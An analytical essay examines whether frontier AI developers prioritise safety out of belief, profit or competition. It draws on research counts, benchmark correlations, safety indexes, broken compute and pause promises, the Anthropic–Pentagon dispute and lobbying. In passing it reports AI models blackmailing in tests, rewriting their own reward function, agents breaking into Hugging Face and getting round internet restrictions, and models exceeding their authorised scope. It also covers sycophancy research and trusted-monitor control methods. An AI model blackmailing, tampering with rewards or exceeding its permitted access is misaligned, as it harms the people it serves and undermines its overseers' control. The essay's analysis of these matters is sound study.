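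It is also easy to find an incentive once the papers have been counted. Delaney and colleagues suggest that explainability rules might make interpretability attractive, because a company that understands its models could comply more easily than its rivals, or unattractive, because progress might bring the rules sooner. They left the companies' values out of the analysis, so they can describe which research the incentives favour but can't measure how much the incentives matter.

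### How the forecasts have held up

Forecasts are a fairer test, because nobody can adjust them afterwards. In September 2024, Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies would do more work on control if outsiders showed it was promising. Ryan Greenblatt and others had recently proposed a control method in which a weaker but trusted model screens the code a stronger model writes and flags possible sabotage for people to check. By 2025, Google DeepMind's safety plan included guarding against a possibly misaligned model, which fits the prediction.

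They also expected more research on power-seeking once models began to show it. That fits Jan Leike's account of how Anthropic responded to blackmail by its models in 2025. In both cases the companies took up a topic when it became useful to them, though a company that cared only about danger would have done the same.

Companies have incentives not to study model organisms. Training a deceptive model may alarm the public, and a court may be more likely to find a company negligent if there is evidence that it knew of a danger. Delaney and colleagues expected companies in general to avoid this research, but thought Anthropic might continue because its researchers had pioneered the approach.

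The count of one paper in 80 was probably too low even then, because each paper could go in only one category. In 2024, for example, Anthropic researchers published a study of a model that tried to rewrite its own reward function. Delaney and colleagues discuss it under power-seeking and note the overlap with model organisms.

The technique has since become easier to use. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) builds four kinds of misaligned model from very small datasets. To make a sycophantic model, the researchers train only on examples in which the user gives a correct answer and the model confirms it. If the model then confirms wrong answers too, it has become sycophantic without being trained on any examples of sycophancy.

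The fact that these methods are cheap doesn't show that frontier developers are using them more. Checking the forecast properly would require repeating the count for 2025 and 2026. If only Anthropic's output had grown, the most likely reason would be its own values. If output had grown at all three companies, that would suggest that Delaney and colleagues had misjudged the incentives, or that the incentives matter less than they thought.

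### When a safety score measures capability

A count of safety papers is also informative only if the papers are about safety. Safetywashing means presenting ordinary product or capability work as progress in safety. For example, a company could train a bigger model and announce that its "safety" score had gone up. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how many safety benchmarks would allow this.

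They compared 26 chat models, starting with twelve tests of general ability in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the results in a matrix *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled the columns so that no test counted for more just because its scores varied more. Then they calculated the first principal component, PC₁, which is the set of weights that spreads the models out as far as possible when the test results are added up. Model *i* gets this score:

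$$\text{capabilities score}_i = (B \cdot \mathrm{PC}_1)_i$$

This single number captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the results. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capabilities score and by a safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The correlation ranges from 100 per cent for identical rankings to −100 per cent for reversed ones. With five models, swapping two adjacent models in one ranking would lower a perfect correlation to 90 per cent.

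| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used to study the supervision of stronger AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
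| Sycophancy | Doesn't simply repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. Ren and colleagues conclude that benchmarks such as MT-Bench are hardly distinct from ability tests. That comparison slightly favours their argument, because a score pooled from twelve tests is less noisy than a score from any one of them, but the correlations are still very high.

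Ren and colleagues give one example involving a frontier developer. The bias benchmark BBQ contains ambiguous questions, which test for prejudice, and unambiguous ones, which mostly test comprehension and are included for contrast. Performance on the unambiguous questions had a 76.8 per cent correlation with capability, but the researchers say Google DeepMind still reported its results on them as a measure of safety.

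A high correlation between capability and safety scores weakens the safety scores as evidence of motive, since a company that cared only about sales would have improved many of them anyway. The safety gains may still be real, because a more capable model may make fewer dangerous mistakes. The two scores could also rise together from separate causes, since companies that can afford large models can also afford more human feedback.

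Boaz Barak observes that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable. This observation has the same weakness, because it could be good news about safety without being evidence of what safety research contributed. Leike's report that extra training data nearly eliminated blackmail is better evidence of that contribution, because the behaviour changed when Anthropic made a specific change.

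The more capable models flattered users more, so avoiding sycophancy correlated negatively with capability. Work on sycophancy is better evidence of concern for safety than a higher MT-Bench score, because greater capability didn't fix the problem and users tend to enjoy flattery.

### Harms that appear after release

Delaney and colleagues counted only research on making models safe to develop. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) also included research on what happens after people start using the models. Its sample was 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. Keyword searches and a language model identified 1,178 of these papers as research on safety and reliability. Each institution received credit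 for a paper in proportion to its share of the authors.

Safety made up a larger share of the companies' papers (about 16 per cent) than of the universities' (12 per cent). But the companies' safety research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. By the end of the period, universities were doing nearly all the research on ethics and bias.

Strauss and colleagues also searched all the papers, including those outside safety, for words connected with high-risk uses and harms. They found such words in about 6 per cent of university papers and 4 per cent of company papers. The universities published more than twice as many papers overall, so it is fairer to compare rates. These are the numbers of papers per thousand, worked out from the totals that Strauss and colleagues report:

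| Topic | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, such as hallucinations and coding errors | 8 | 16 |
| Medicine | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 10 | 6 |
| Behaviour, such as sycophancy, persuasion and addiction | 4 | 4 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 4 | 5 |

The companies studied accuracy at twice the rate that universities did and misinformation at about a third of the universities' rate, as the commercial explanation predicts. A customer who receives a false answer may cancel a subscription, whereas misinformation mostly harms people who have no contract with the developer.

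The numbers are small, though, with the companies' rate for behaviour based on just six papers. The finance category would also include a study that merely used a language model to analyse financial news. A lack of papers doesn't prove a lack of work, because companies revise their models in response to user complaints without publishing anything. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have good reason to keep such findings private, since a detailed record of a product's harms could help someone suing them.

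They blame the gaps on both commercial incentives and what they call "x-risk" ideology, a concern with existential risk that treats the model itself as the source of danger. People who fear that AI will escape human control will study the model before its release, but so will people who want a better product. Either belief or commercial incentives could therefore explain the shift towards alignment, and we can't distinguish between these explanations from the counts alone.

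The wider field is also divided between safety and ethics. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) sorts 6,442 papers by vocabulary. About 45 per cent used only safety terms, 46 per cent used only ethics terms, and less than 10 per cent used both.

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) looked at two harms that universities also neglect: deskilling, in which people lose abilities because they leave the work to AI, and addiction to chatbots. They searched the technical documents that seven developers published between 2022 and 2025 and found a great deal about hate speech, dangerous content, malicious users and factual errors, but very little about what heavy use does to people's minds.

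They then searched the papers at leading AI conferences. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 were about AI safety and ten were about cognitive or mental health. Two of the papers they found were about addiction and none were about deskilling.

A company has an obvious reason to avoid the subject, because the remedy may be to persuade customers to use its product less. University researchers don't have that reason, but they also published almost nothing on it at these conferences. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that academics follow the industry's lead because it has the money, the computing power and much of the talent. They also point out that a slur is visible in a single answer, while damage to someone's thinking may take many conversations to appear. These are their own impressions, which they haven't tested.

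If academics follow the industry, universities are a poor guide to what people would study without commercial pressure. The companies' neglect of the subject is weaker evidence of a profit motive if the subject is just hard to measure. Difficulty probably isn't the whole explanation, since Chalkidis and Søgaard also say that academics elsewhere have given deskilling and addiction considerable attention.

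### Developers that stress safety less

Meta and Elon Musk's xAI compete in the same market as the three leading developers. If the market or the race determined how much a company did about safety, these two would do about as much as the leaders. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) suggests they do less. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies in six areas for the index, using public information and the companies' survey answers.

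Anthropic came first in the 2026 AI Safety Index with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Their scores were 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, according to *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (eWEEK, 2026). Meta was fourth with a D+, according to the Korean newspaper article *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (민, 2026). DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI all failed. xAI scored 0.65, according to *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East).

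The ranking gives some support to the belief explanation, because the top three companies are those whose founders were most concerned about large-scale risks. But a leader's public statements don't reliably predict the company's grade. Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a moratorium, yet his company received a failing grade and ranked three places below Meta, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has played down the danger.

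Different customers could also explain part of the gap, because a company that sells to banks and hospitals has more reason to look careful than one that makes its money from advertising. Competition explains the ranking less well, because all these companies have rivals. To explain why their grades run from C+ to F, it would have to be combined with some other difference between them, such as how far behind they are.

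The grades measure openness as well as safety. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't answer the survey, and all but Alibaba got an F. Not answering probably lowered their grades. Mistral said the framework didn't suit its approach of releasing models for anyone to download and modify.

The ranking can also change quickly. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that Meta rose from sixth to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Founders' beliefs rarely change that fast, so these shifts probably reflect new policies and disclosures. The Future of Life Institute wants the index to put pressure on companies' reputations, and such pressure gives companies a commercial reason to improve their grades whatever they believe.

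The reviewers judged all nine companies to be failing on existential safety, which includes preparing for AI that matches human intelligence. Customers have little reason to pay for that work, but it may also be the hardest to do well.

### Research before revenue, and without it

RLHF is older than the products it improved. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Dario Amodei and Jan Leike, published an early version in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. OpenAI was then a non-profit with little to sell. DeepMind had commercial interests, since it had belonged to Google since 2014, but it had no chatbot business to protect.

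The timing makes it unlikely that executives chose RLHF research to improve a chatbot. It better fits the weaker commercial explanation, that profitable research grows faster. Belief can explain why RLHF research began, while profit can explain how much of it there is now.

Other interests from that period had less commercial success. According to Strauss and colleagues, OpenAI's early work included evaluating models already in use, but its focus later moved towards existential risk and profitable applications. DeepMind published tests in 2021 of how well AI agents cooperate, and it still had a team working on such questions in 2024. Google DeepMind's published research on generative AI fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. Strauss and colleagues link the fall to its change from a pure research lab into the developer of Gemini, and cite reports that it was holding back papers for competitive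 reasons.

Groups that have never had a product also do a lot of technical research. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is spending £59 million on a form of safety by design. Its researchers hope to specify precisely what a safe system must do, then build systems with a mathematical proof that the risk is below a set level. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models from the leading companies and, as Smart and colleagues note, runs a £15 million programme of alignment research. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, supports work on how AI systems interact. Greenblatt's work on control came from Redwood Research, another non-profit.

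So a group doesn't need a product to be interested in technical safety, but groups without one do seem to choose different technical topics. Safety by design, multi-agent safety and control together account for two of the 80 company papers that Delaney and colleagues counted, yet each has had serious backing from someone with no product to sell. Commercial motives therefore seem to explain which technical problems a company studies better than they explain why it studies technical problems at all.

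The difference in topics may have causes other than profit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, spent years trying to make ideas such as agency rigorous so that people could design AI in a more principled way. It has since moved away from that work because it grew pessimistic about getting results in time. A company might avoid safety by design for the same reason. It might also reasonably leave a topic to a government that was already spending £59 million on it.

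Groups without products don't all do technical work either, and some evidently study institutions. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) draws its sample of AI safety research from the developers, Redwood Research and the AI Security Institute, but also from the Centre for the Governance of AI and a similar group at Oxford.

Many of these groups are close to the developers, which weakens the comparison. In 2024 Amodei sat on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation, as did Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind. Joe Carlsmith moved to Anthropic from Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research. Many people in the field also belong to the community that Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues described, and non-profits staffed from one community hardly offer independent opinions.

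Groups with and without products share staff and a community, so their agreement is weak evidence that technical safety is the right priority. People who read the same arguments can all make the same mistake. But this overlap makes it easier to see how having a product affects a group's research, because the groups hold similar beliefs and differ mainly in whether they have something to sell.

Shared money is more of a problem, because it could expose a group that sells nothing to commercial influence. A donor who owned shares in a developer might prefer research that helped it. A researcher who hoped to work at Anthropic might choose a topic Anthropic was hiring for. Delaney and colleagues also point out that a company may prefer outside testers who set easier tests, which gives testers a reason to be lenient. Government institutes have public funding, but they still need the companies'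 cooperation to test unreleased models.

This kind of influence would tend to make the outsiders' research resemble the companies' own. It could help explain why both favour technical work, but not why the outsiders funded safety by design while the companies published so little on it.

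## What developers have done when safety cost them money

A company can publish a lot of safety research without losing sales, so decisions that cost it money are better evidence of its motives. A developer that cared only about profit would usually decide the other way. Since 2022, frontier developers have broken or withdrawn some promises that were expensive to keep, but they have also held back products and refused a powerful customer.

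### OpenAI's promise of computing power

When OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The promise was expensive because OpenAI could otherwise use the chips running alignment experiments to train and run products that earn money and help it keep up with its rivals.

OpenAI promised 20 per cent of its computing power to a safety team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Half a dozen people familiar with the team said it never got anything close to that amount (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). The team's quarterly computing budgets fell far short of the promised share, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year into its planned four years. Leike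 wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Tech Brew, summarising a later New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at around 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware.

OpenAI never told the team how to count the 20 per cent. One of Kahn's sources said it could have meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 per cent at first and the bulk in the fourth year. The last reading is a weak defence of OpenAI, because the company closed the team before the bulk was due, leaving nobody to receive it.

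The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total had since quadrupled, the promised 20 per cent would have been only 5 per cent of the new total. Growth would therefore have made the promise easier to keep, so an unexpected rise in its cost is a poor excuse for not keeping it.

OpenAI didn't answer Kahn's questions. After Leike left, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that relied more on testing models in development than on theories about future ones. They may sincerely have changed their minds about which research should get the chips. According to Tech Brew, Altman later admitted in an interview that he wasn't in tune with much of traditional AI safety.

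If OpenAI had changed its mind, the broken promise would be less cynical, but that wouldn't help the belief explanation much. OpenAI had said that it had no way to control a superintelligence and needed to find one, and it then withheld the promised resources from the people looking for a way. The commercial explanation accounts for this easily, because tests of current models help to sell them. So does the race explanation, because a company trying to stay ahead has no chips to spare.

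Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman, who was soon reinstated. Another said the team had been short of chips from the start. The sources thought that without Sutskever nobody on the team had enough influence to win an argument about computing power. This fits the weaker commercial explanation, since an unprofitable project lost out when managers divided the budget. All the sources were anonymous, and some feared for their jobs or their shares, but they agreed that the team was short of computing power.

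### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Keeping that promise could have meant holding back a finished model for months while competitors sold theirs.

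On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which doesn't contain the promise. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

1. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. By the time slower laboratory studies finished, more powerful models were available.
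2. There was "an anti-regulatory political climate", so governments hadn't stepped in as it had hoped.
3. Some of the safeguards for more dangerous models would be "very hard to meet unilaterally". A report by RAND, an American research institute, called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) calls this a collective action problem. If one developer paused and others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An Anthropic executive told TIME more bluntly that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

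Two of the three reasons clearly fit the race explanation. The third, uncertainty about tests, fits less directly. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases anyway, so the uncertainty didn't stop the policy from working inside the company, but it did make it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.

The promises that Anthropic kept are also roughly what a developer worried about rivals would write, because they cover cases where caution wouldn't hand the lead to a less careful developer. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its serious competitors can make such an argument, it promises to delay until its own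 precautions are at least as good as theirs.

But these promises are narrow. Anthropic defines a "highly capable" model, roughly, as one that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that helps to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has a lead and whether its competitors' arguments are good enough. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but that doesn't commit it to anything.

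The timing could also point to a commercial motive. Anthropic admits that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses and reckless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen". It had put the previous level of safeguards in place "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", and it dropped the promise before the expensive levels applied. Nine months later it sold shares to the public, and investors presumably prefer a company that hasn't promised to stop.

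Anthropic's decision to drop the promise openly counts against the most cynical explanation. It had never properly defined the safeguards for the higher levels, so it could have kept the promise and quietly written definitions that were easy to satisfy. That would probably have attracted less criticism. Anthropic says it rejected this option because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy. This account is Anthropic's own, but the change itself was public.

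*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. It accepts that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself. If the policy allowed for this from the start, Anthropic broke no promise in 2026, but the 2023 promise was also weaker evidence of its motives than many people assumed.

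Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, keeps the same structure. Anthropic has added some outside checks since February, including one under which its oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can now approve the experts who review its risk reports. The company's board still approves any change to the policy and only has to consult the trust.

### Models that Anthropic held back

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic says it chose to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it, and began deploying it in 2023 once "the gap between it and the public state of the art" was smaller. By waiting, Anthropic may have lost the chance to introduce the public to chatbots.

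A loss is good evidence of motive only if the company expected it. In spring 2022 Anthropic couldn't have known how popular ChatGPT would be, so it may have thought it was giving up much less than it was. A new company might also have waited for ordinary reasons, such as an unfinished product. Still, Anthropic's account fits the race explanation well, because the company says it held back while a release would have pushed the field forward and stopped once others had nearly caught up. The benefit of waiting depended on secrecy, since rivals who heard how good Claude was would have had a reason to hurry anyway.

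*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on a forum for effective altruists, claims that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. If this account is accurate, Anthropic held back only until it could compete with the leading developers.

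Anthropic held back a model again in April 2026, when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to a few vetted companies because of the model's skill at finding security flaws. This time it had a large business and could estimate what it was giving up. In May, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and a harsh critic of Anthropic, called Mythos "a separate national security moment", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His opinion makes it harder to dismiss the danger as marketing.

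The restriction may still have suited the business. If criminals had used Mythos to break into hospitals, Anthropic could have faced lawsuits, angry customers and new regulation. Anthropic also released another advanced model, Claude Fable 5, in June, so customers who were content with that model waited only about two months.

The cost of such a delay depends on what customers do in the meantime. Suppose a model would bring in $500 million a month. If every customer waits, a two-month delay only postpones $1 billion of sales. If a fifth of them switch to a rival, the company loses $100 million a month for as long as they stay there. A developer with a clear lead loses fewer customers by waiting, so Anthropic's restraint with Mythos is weak evidence of what it would do if it were in second place.

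### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic's most expensive decision concerned a Pentagon contract. The company signed the $200 million agreement in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon later asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use it for mass surveillance inside the United States or for fully autonomous weapons.

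When the talks failed, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This label, which the government normally uses for firms tied to foreign adversaries, allowed the Pentagon to stop its contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* notes that Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March 2026, four days after announcing it. Seventeen former officials later told the appeals court that he had reached his conclusion before finding reasons for it.

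Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business and damaged its reputation. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, stresses that the figure is the company's own estimate and not a sum set by a court.

The Pentagon had used two different laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, a federal judge in California struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

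Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains how the two courts could reach different results. The California judge held that the law in her case required a bad motive, and found that Anthropic had none. The appeals court didn't dispute that finding, but held that the law in its case didn't require a bad motive. At one agency, Claude had refused to answer some researchers' questions, and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The majority thought it reasonable to worry that Claude might refuse to cooperate while lives were at stake. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had already resolved the refusals.

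Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. At the end of November, Anthropic had one victory, one defeat and a request still undecided. Michael said on 20 November that the Pentagon wasn't using Claude for "war activities", although Freedom Bunker also cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon had used Anthropic's models to support operations against Iran after the talks collapsed.

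A company interested only in profit might have refused the original terms. The contract was tiny compared with the $81.3 billion Anthropic later raised from investors, and the refusal could have won it goodwill among staff and customers. Anthropic probably didn't foresee in February that the government would treat it like a hostile foreign supplier. But it knew by March, and in November it was still in court instead of accepting the Pentagon's terms. If its estimate of its losses is even roughly right, goodwill seems too small a reward to explain why it kept fighting. Giving in by then would also have been humiliating, so stubbornness may be part of the reason.

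The race explanation also fits this case poorly. Anthropic's refusal left the Pentagon's work to any competitor willing to accept the terms. A developer that wants to stay at the frontier because its rivals are careless shouldn't want them to have such a powerful customer.

The dispute is good evidence that Anthropic will lose money for a principle, but the principle has little to do with a belief that engineering can make AI safe. Anthropic was trying to control what a customer did with a working model, and aligning the model more closely with its developer's intentions can't settle that. It relied on a contract term, which is an institutional measure, though a weak one because Anthropic could drop it whenever it liked. The case therefore supports the view that Anthropic's concern about AI is sincere, but not that it emphasises technical safety because it thinks technology will be enough.

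The ruling could also affect what other companies are willing to refuse. In their brief, the former officials warned that no company could keep a promise of safe development if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation. A developer that refuses similar terms now can see in advance what it might lose, so its refusal would be clearer evidence of its motives than Anthropic's was in February.

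### Pauses after security incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused training for two weeks and announced new security protocols. The pause covered only part of OpenAI's training. Axios reported that it applied to the reinforcement learning that prepares the company's latest models for deployment.

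OpenAI went further in September, when it paused other training of its most capable models after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

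These decisions may have cost less than they appear to, even though frontier developers spend enormous sums on chips and make money by selling new models. A company can move idle chips to other work, as OpenAI did with most of the computing power that Astra lost in August. GPT-6.1 was an update to a model that OpenAI already sold, so shelving it didn't leave the company without a product.

A company may also pause to protect itself. After a break-in, it has to worry about lawsuits, regulators and customers who fear its agents will attack them next. Suppose a pause costs $200 million and prevents an accident that would cost the company $2 billion. If managers put the chance of the accident at 2 per cent, the pause saves $40 million on average, and a company that cares only about profit will carry on. If a break-in persuades them that the chance is 15 per cent, the pause saves $300 million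 on average, and the same company will stop.

A pause after an incident is therefore much weaker evidence of motive than a pause before one. Suppose the chance that a developer pauses after a break-in is 0.9 if the belief explanation is right, and 0.8 if either the profit or the competition explanation is right. If all three explanations start with a probability of one-third, the pause raises belief only to 36 per cent and lowers the other two only to 32 per cent each.

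This objection applies most strongly to the August pause, which followed an attack on another company. It applies less to GPT-6.1, because OpenAI found the fault in its own tests before it had harmed anyone outside the company. Even then, OpenAI may have been avoiding a bad product launch, since businesses wouldn't want to buy an agent that ignores its limits. The pauses are also a problem for the race explanation, because a developer that feared being overtaken by careless rivals would be reluctant to stop without them, and OpenAI stopped twice. But two weeks probably wouldn't have worried it much. A pause that lasted many months, after customers and lawyers had lost interest, would be far better evidence that a developer was holding back its models for some reason other than self-protection.

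A critic could also raise this objection to every pause, since any precaution protects the company from something. A fairer test compares what the company gave up with what it could have expected to lose without the precaution. OpenAI's pauses could plausibly have saved it more than they cost. That is harder to argue for Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, because the refusal brought on the damage instead of preventing it.

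### How well developers keep their voluntary promises

Individual cases may be unrepresentative, because people remember dramatic ones. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether companies kept a whole set of promises. Sixteen companies, including the three leading developers, made these eight commitments to the American government in 2023 and 2024, on matters such as testing, security and public reporting.

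The researchers broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on 76 per cent of the scores, and settled the rest in discussion with colleagues. On average, companies earned 53 per cent of the points.

Every company reported what its models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since capabilities help to sell a model. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, and the average was 17 per cent. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9 per cent, which is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks.) The commercial explanation predicts this pattern,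 though a company may also keep quiet about its security to avoid helping thieves.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but its result shows the limits of the method. It earned the point for advancing safety research even though it disbanded its Superalignment team during the period covered. Wang and colleagues left out press reports and gave companies credit for a helpful step even if they had also done something contradictory. Their scores show whether a company could point to some evidence for each promise, but not whether keeping it had cost anything.

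Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined what companies promise in the first place. Working for SaferAI, a non-profit, they scored twelve safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and decides who is responsible. A firm "we will" earns more than "we may consider". Eight companies appear in both studies:

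| Company | White House promises with public evidence | Score for safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google (Google DeepMind's framework) | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The scores for frameworks are low partly because SaferAI compared a young industry with ones that have had decades of practice. OpenAI and Anthropic stand out among the developers, which fits the idea that their founders' worries about AI still have some effect. Google DeepMind fits less well, since it scored slightly lower than Meta, whose chief executive has played down the danger. Google DeepMind lost marks because its framework relies heavily on phrases that leave the decision open. Anthropic's 34 per cent includes credit for commitments it has since dropped, because the study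 scored the policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

Stelling and colleagues warn that several companies measure acceptable risk against what their competitors do, which could let standards slip across all of them. Companies that promise only to be as careful as each other can all become less careful without breaking that promise. They also found that companies may not keep even strong written promises. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the report on test results that it had promised in its framework.

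Their most useful figure for judging motives is what they call the peer ceiling, the score a company would get if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. That score is 54 per cent, three times the median of 18 per cent. At least one competitor has already made each of those commitments, so a company can't easily claim that they're impossible.

The gap is widest for governance, which covers matters such as audits, board oversight and who can stop a launch. The ceiling there is 75 per cent and the median 20, compared with 39 and 17 for analysing risk. Companies may need better science to measure a model's danger properly, but not to appoint a senior executive responsible for risk. More than half of the twelve frameworks scored zero on that criterion. Most of these companies could easily afford the salary, so a likelier obstacle is that an executive with real authority could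 delay a product.

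## How developers treat laws, pauses and outside oversight

The way developers treat legislators and outside auditors is a good test of the three explanations because, unlike a risk executive who can stop a launch, these people don't work for the company. A developer that believed safety had only technical solutions would mostly ignore them, one that cared about profit would resist expensive rules, and one that feared careless rivals would want rules that bound every developer.

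A company's public support for a law is easy to misread, because it costs the company something only if it changes the outcome. If a rule would cost a developer $1 billion, and the developer's endorsement raises the chance of it passing from 50 to 60 per cent, the endorsement costs $100 million on average. If the rule is certain to pass or certain to fail, the endorsement is nearly free and still earns goodwill. The changes a company asks for are often better evidence of its position, because they concern the parts it would have to comply with.

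### What developers asked legislators to change

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on uses of AI that it classes as "high-risk". TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had privately argued to European officials that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 wasn't high-risk in itself. The final law doesn't automatically class such systems as high-risk, which saves their makers considerable expense, though it gives them separate duties. Other companies had lobbied for the same thing, so OpenAI wasn't solely responsible for the outcome. In 2025 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the law's voluntary code of practice, and Meta refused.

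The companies differed more over California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have made developers of the most expensive models take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. In a letter that July, Anthropic asked legislators to drop a proposed state agency and to limit penalties largely to cases where harm had occurred or was imminent. Legislators made most of those changes, which lowered Anthropic's likely costs and weakened the bill. Amodei then told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he wasn't certain.

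OpenAI opposed even the weakened bill, arguing that the federal government should set the rules and that a state law could drive talent out of California. Google and Meta objected too. OpenAI's opposition fits poorly with the race explanation, because the bill would have applied to every developer doing business in California, including all the American rivals OpenAI had reason to fear, and Congress had no comparable bill close to passing.

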